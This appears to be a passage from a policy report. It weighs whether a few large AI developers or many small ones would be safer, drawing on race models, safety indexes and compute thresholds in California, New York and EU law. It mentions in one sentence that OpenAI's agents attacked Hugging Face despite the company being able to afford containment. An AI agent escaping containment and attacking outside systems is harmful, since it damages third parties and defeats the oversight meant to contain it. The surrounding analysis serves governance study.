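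Companies also score higher on the index for publishing information. Answering the survey is one of the indicators, and the five developers that did so have the five highest scores. A small developer may have careful staff but nobody to write policies and fill in forms. The Future of Life Institute says it cannot easily separate poor disclosure from poor safety, or measure a company's culture. The institute is also not neutral, since it campaigns against building superintelligence until that can be done safely, and one indicator is whether a company has endorsed the statement behind that campaign.

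Differences in law also make the comparison harder. California now requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, while China relies more on registration and government standards. The institute therefore gave its experts a summary of the Chinese rules, which it suggests may partly explain why Chinese companies make fewer voluntary commitments.

Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index covers more small developers, though it measures only disclosure. By this measure, small developers can be very open or very secretive, with or without investors. In May 2024 the open research project BigCode scored 85 out of 100, and the start-ups AI21 Labs and Aleph Alpha scored 75 each, well above OpenAI's 49 and Google's 47. Another start-up, Adept, scored lowest, at 33. In the December 2025 edition, Midjourney, a small image-generation company with no outside investors, tied with xAI for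 last place at 14.

Comparing one company before and after a change of control would be a fairer test of structure, because its staff, leaders and legal duties would vary less. xAI's loss of public benefit corporation status could have allowed this comparison, but the first AI Safety Index came out six months too late to cover the company's earlier behavior.

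## Whether a few large developers or many small ones would be safer

A careful owner can make one developer safer but cannot control its rivals, so safety depends on the number of developers as well as who runs them. People who prefer a few large developers worry that competition among many would push all of them to take less care over safety. Those who prefer many small developers worry about the power a few companies would have, and about mistakes that no outsider could catch.

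### How a race can reduce safety

The best-known formal argument for fewer developers is a simple model of a race. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, imagine several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. The model gives each team a random capability between 0 and a maximum, µ. The team then chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow it down, so:

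score = capability − safety level

The team with the highest score builds its AI first. If its safety level is 0.7, the AI has a 70% chance of working safely and otherwise causes a disaster. A safe win is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A team that loses to a safe rival gets 1 minus its own enmity, which runs from 0 (it does not care who wins) to 1 (a rival's success is as bad as a disaster).

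Suppose µ is 1.5, enmity is 1, and neither of two teams knows its own capability or the other's. Each has an even chance of winning. If one team cuts its safety level by 0.01, its chance of winning rises by 0.01 ÷ 1.5, or about 0.67 percentage points. A win is valuable only if the AI works, so the gain is 0.67 points times the safety level. The cut also adds one percentage point to the risk of disaster in the half of cases where the team would have won anyway, a loss of 0.5 points. The gain equals the loss at a safety level of 0.75, which leaves a 25% chance of disaster.

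With five teams, each expects to win only a fifth of the time, so the same cut costs it 0.2 points instead of 0.5. The balance moves to a safety level of 0.3, and the chance of disaster rises to 70%. Extra teams add danger because each one is less likely to win, so its own carelessness is less likely to matter. The general rule, when teams know nothing about capabilities, is:

safety level = µ ÷ (enmity × number of teams), up to a maximum of 1

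The table uses Armstrong and colleagues' formulas to give the chance of disaster in other cases, with µ still at 1.5.

| Teams | Enmity | Teams know nobody's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 25% | 50% | 52% |
| 5 | 1 | 70% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 33% | 30% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 40% | 58% | 54% |

When teams know their own or their rivals' capabilities, the risk rises because they can tell when skimping on safety would help them win. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to skimp, and a leader that knows a rival is close behind has to skimp to stay ahead. Adding teams can lower the risk, though. If µ is 5, enmity is 0.5 and each team knows only its own capability, the chance of disaster falls from 3% with two teams to 1.3% with five. Only weaker teams skimp on safety in that case, and they are less likely to beat four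 rivals than one.

The result depends heavily on µ, and nobody knows the right value for real developers. A high µ means that teams differ a lot in skill and gain relatively little by skipping precautions. With µ at 5, the 70% in the five-team example falls to zero.

The model also assumes that a fifth team is as likely to win as any of the other four. Most of the small developers in this debate are months behind the frontier, so adding one would change the race much less than adding another developer like OpenAI. The model also gives every team the same payoff of zero after a disaster, as *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out. A developer that expected to suffer more than its rivals from its own accident would have a stronger reason to be careful.

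Some experimental evidence suggests that pressure makes people reckless. According to *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), people in contests often take greater risks when they are unlikely to win or when the winner takes more of the prize. If companies behave the same way, the developers most tempted to skip precautions are those that are behind but still hope to lead.

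### What happens when developers can react

Teams in the 2013 model choose a safety level once and cannot respond to each other. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms can change speed at any time while safety research advances steadily. A disaster that ends both firms' profits becomes more likely as the leading firm gets further ahead of safety research. If the risk is low, both firms race. If it is high, mutual restraint is stable but perpetual racing is not. At intermediate levels, either can happen. Hidden progress makes restraint harder, because a firm can build a bigger lead before its rival finds out.

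Knowing about rivals therefore helps in the newer model, whereas it does harm in the older one. The newer result seems more relevant to companies that release AI systems every few months and watch each other closely.

Trust between developers also matters. In *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), firms that can immediately see when another stops, and that know each other to be rational, will not go past a certain point. This holds for any number of firms, but if trust is low enough, they race until disaster. Trust is harder to establish among many developers. If each developer independently had a 95% chance of being willing to stop, the chance that all of them would be willing is 90% for two developers but only 36% for twenty.

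*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) comes closest to comparing a few large developers with many small ones. In its model, firms divide limited resources between speed and safety. Splitting the same total among more firms shifts spending towards speed and raises the risk of disaster. Beyond a certain number, firms keep racing even though they expect AGI to do more harm than good, because a rival's disaster would harm them anyway. Giving each firm more money always brings AGI sooner, and makes the outcome safer when there are few firms but more dangerous when there are many.

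### Safety as a fixed cost

Large developers may also find safety work easier to afford. Testing whether a model can help with biological weapons and protecting its parameters from spies each cost about the same whether the model has a thousand users or a billion. If a serious programme cost $50 million a year, a figure invented for illustration, that would be two and a half times what Arcee spent on four models, but less than 0.1% of Anthropic's revenue at its third-quarter rate.

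Some safety risks grow with a company's size. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) assumes that accidents rise in proportion to the number of tokens a model processes. A large company also has more staff and AI agents that could leak a model or do damage. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face even though the company could easily have afforded better containment.

Governments can take on part of the cost of testing models, as British and American testers did when they examined Kimi K3's hacking abilities. The cost of security is harder to share, because each developer has to protect its own parameters. A developer that publishes its parameters avoids that expense, but it cannot withdraw a model that turns out to be dangerous.

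### What more developers would add

The strongest argument for more developers is that they would spread power among more people. Taking over a country has always required the cooperation of many people, such as soldiers, officials and engineers, who can refuse. Advanced AI could do much of their work. If two companies had most of the world's computing power, as Patel expects by 2028, a handful of people would decide what the best AI did for everyone else. Safety proposals can raise the same worry. Fudenberg and Koh note that after Dario Amodei called in September 2026 for slower frontier development, critics warned that government intervention could mainly protect the established companies.

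This argument requires several developers at the frontier, but they need not be small. Five large rivals with different owners can limit each other's power, provided they do not work together. Access to a slightly older model would protect customers from high prices or loss of service, but it would help much less against someone using a far stronger model in a direct contest.

Independent reviewers only need access to a model to check it, so they don't have to build a rival. If five reviewers work separately and each has a 30% chance of spotting a flaw, there is an 83% chance that at least one will find it. METR identified weaknesses in Anthropic's risk report because the company showed it evidence that the public had not seen.

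Unlike extra reviewers, extra developers increase the risk of a disaster, since one careless developer is enough to cause one. If each developer had an independent 2% chance of causing a disaster in a given year, the total risk that year would be about 10% with five developers and 64% with fifty. Wanting many reviewers and few developers is therefore consistent.

Small developers may also be less independent than they look, because those that distil the same few models could inherit the same flaws. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) find in *AI Safety and Competition* that firms with similar technology are more likely to race into premature releases.

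Open research also depends more on access to models than on leading the field. Outsiders can study a model's inner workings only if they have its parameters, and training data such as Ai2's helps them trace a behaviour to its source. They seldom need the best model for this, although some dangers may appear only in the strongest ones. But releasing the parameters also gives them to criminals. Jayson Lynch, who worked on the Meek Models paper, told Murray that wide access "makes oversight and safety much harder". The researchers describe a brief "governance window" in which large organisations are still ahead and regulators can prepare better rules.

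### Where the law draws the line

American state laws have so far concentrated on large developers. California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations. Later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning count towards the total. Frontier developers must publish basic facts about each new frontier model and report serious safety incidents. Only those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year must also publish and follow a safety framework.

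New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to the law firm Davis Polk. The New York State Senate's amended text of the *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses the same two thresholds. It gives developers 72 hours to report most serious incidents, compared with 15 days in California, and exempts academic research at the state's universities. Illinois has also passed a frontier AI law, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

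The EU AI Act also has a compute threshold, as the compliance company Secure Privacy points out. As adopted in 2024, the Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The European Commission can also designate models below that threshold as carrying systemic risk.

| Law | Compute threshold | Revenue threshold | Developers covered |
|---|---|---|---|
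| California SB 53 | More than 10^26 | More than $500 million for the full duties | Probably OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceXAI |
| New York RAISE Act | More than 10^26 | More than $500 million for the full duties | Probably the same five, for models developed or used in New York |
| EU AI Act | More than 10^25 | None | Probably the same five, and any smaller developer above the line that offers its model in the EU |

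The known training runs of small developers are below even the European threshold, though Moonshot's Kimi K3 may well be above it. A company with no sales, such as Safe Superintelligence, is exempt from the framework requirement in both states but would still have to report incidents if it trained a model using more than 10^26 operations.

California's legislators meant to spare smaller companies. A California Assembly committee analysis lists changes made to address opponents' concerns, including raising the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million and removing independent audits. But the final law states that smaller companies' models may one day pose catastrophic risks and need further legislation.

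That day looks closer now that Anthropic has disclosed that most of its 2026 models took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. Those models are not "frontier models" under California's SB 53, even though some of them advanced the frontier. Anthropic is still a large frontier developer if it has trained one model above that threshold, but the law does not require it to publish a report on the models below it.

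A lower threshold would cover more companies. At the central rates used earlier, 10^25 FLOP costs about $19 million, which a well-funded start-up can afford. *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (24/7 Wall St., 2026) reports that the investor David Sacks made this objection to a federal bill that Anthropic had drafted with a 10^25 FLOP threshold.

Any fixed compute threshold also becomes outdated. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* puts the doubling time of algorithmic efficiency at 16 months. At that rate, a model that needs 10^26 FLOP today would need 10^25 in about four and a half years. At MIRI's median catch-up rate, that tenfold drop would take ten months.

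International agreements have the same problem. backslashN calls the disclosure bad news for proposals such as Plan A, which would slow AI development by monitoring every computing cluster big enough to matter. If smaller clusters are enough, secret projects become easier. Nesov replied that the effect depends on how much compute the dangerous abilities require. He guesses that even with this year's better methods, matching Anthropic's Fable 5.0 would take about 10^26 FLOP. If he is right, monitoring large clusters would still be useful, but perhaps not for long.

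### Rules based on spending or tests

A spending threshold remains in force when training gets cheaper. New York's original law defined a large developer as one that had spent over $100 million on computing for frontier models, and it covered some distilled models that cost more than $5 million, according to the legal news site Mondaq. An amendment replaced the spending test with a revenue test, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, and the amended text no longer mentions distillation.

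SB 27, a Californian bill introduced in December 2026, would again use spending to decide which developers to regulate. *Analyzing SB 27* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), whose writers support the bill and have advised one of its sponsors, explains that it would cover developers that spent more than $1 billion on frontier research in the past year and have trained a model above 10^25 FLOP. These developers could devote only a set share of their compute to frontier research and would have to wait before using a new model in that research. The bill also sets minimum spending on safety and security, according to *RTFB* (Mowshowitz, 2026). OpenAI and Anthropic would clearly qualify, but MiniMax and Z.ai spent far too little in the latest figures. Spending is a good guide to which developers might lead, but a threshold based on it could miss those that might release a cheap, dangerous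 copy.

Rules based on tested capability would cover both large and small developers. A model that gave expert help with a biological weapon would face the same restrictions whoever built it. But developers can't test a model before it exists, so they would not know in advance which rules applied. Testing would also bring back the fixed cost for small companies. SB 53 lets large developers set their own capability thresholds. A Massachusetts proposal would require them to hire independent evaluators every four months, and it has divided Anthropic from other large companies, according to The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill*.

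The best approach is probably to test models above a fairly low compute or spending threshold, then base the developer's obligations on the results. If a government paid for the first tests, the burden on start-ups would be small. California's Department of Technology has to recommend any changes to the SB 53 definitions by January 1, 2027. It must consider whether developers can tell before training that a rule applies to them, and whether outsiders can verify it. Compute and spending meet these criteria better than capability alone.

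### Public and joint development

A public or jointly funded project could make the race safer by reducing the number of teams and the enmity between them. In the earlier table, going from five teams with an enmity of 1 to two teams with an enmity of 0.5 cuts the chance of disaster from 75% to 30% when everyone's capability is known. A public project also wouldn't need to satisfy investors or win customers, so it could wait when a model seemed unsafe.

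A public AI developer could operate alongside private ones. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that a cautious public competitor can improve the outcome in some circumstances. It could encourage private rivals to be more careful too, and Switzerland is pursuing a similar idea (UChicago Harris, 2026). But rivals would have little reason to respond to a project far behind them, and keeping up would cost tens of billions of dollars a year.

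Public computing for researchers is a cheaper option. SB 53 creates a consortium to plan CalCompute, a public computing cluster that Morrison Foerster (2025) describes as a way to expand access. The cluster would support independent checks and open research without having a public body develop frontier models.

The main objection to public development is that governments race too. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues against the view that a government should try to slow other countries' developers but not its own. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that countries may have to choose between advancing their AI and adopting safety measures that slow it, especially if they think other countries are not adopting such measures.

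In the race model, when everyone's capability is known, five companies with an enmity of 0.5 have a 54% chance of disaster, while two governments with an enmity of 1 have a 52% chance. Merging each country's developers would therefore barely reduce the risk if it turned a commercial race into a national one. It would also give the most powerful AI to a government that already has an army and a police force.

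A project shared between rival countries would avoid much of this, but it would require trust that they do not have. A more realistic start would be better ways to check what each side is doing. More than 1,300 computer scientists have urged the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for pacing AI development, according to Fudenberg and Koh. But their paper *Racing to Ruin* finds that at intermediate levels of trust, somewhat faster detection can tempt each side to wait for the other to stop first. Stopping early becomes stable again only when detection is fast enough.
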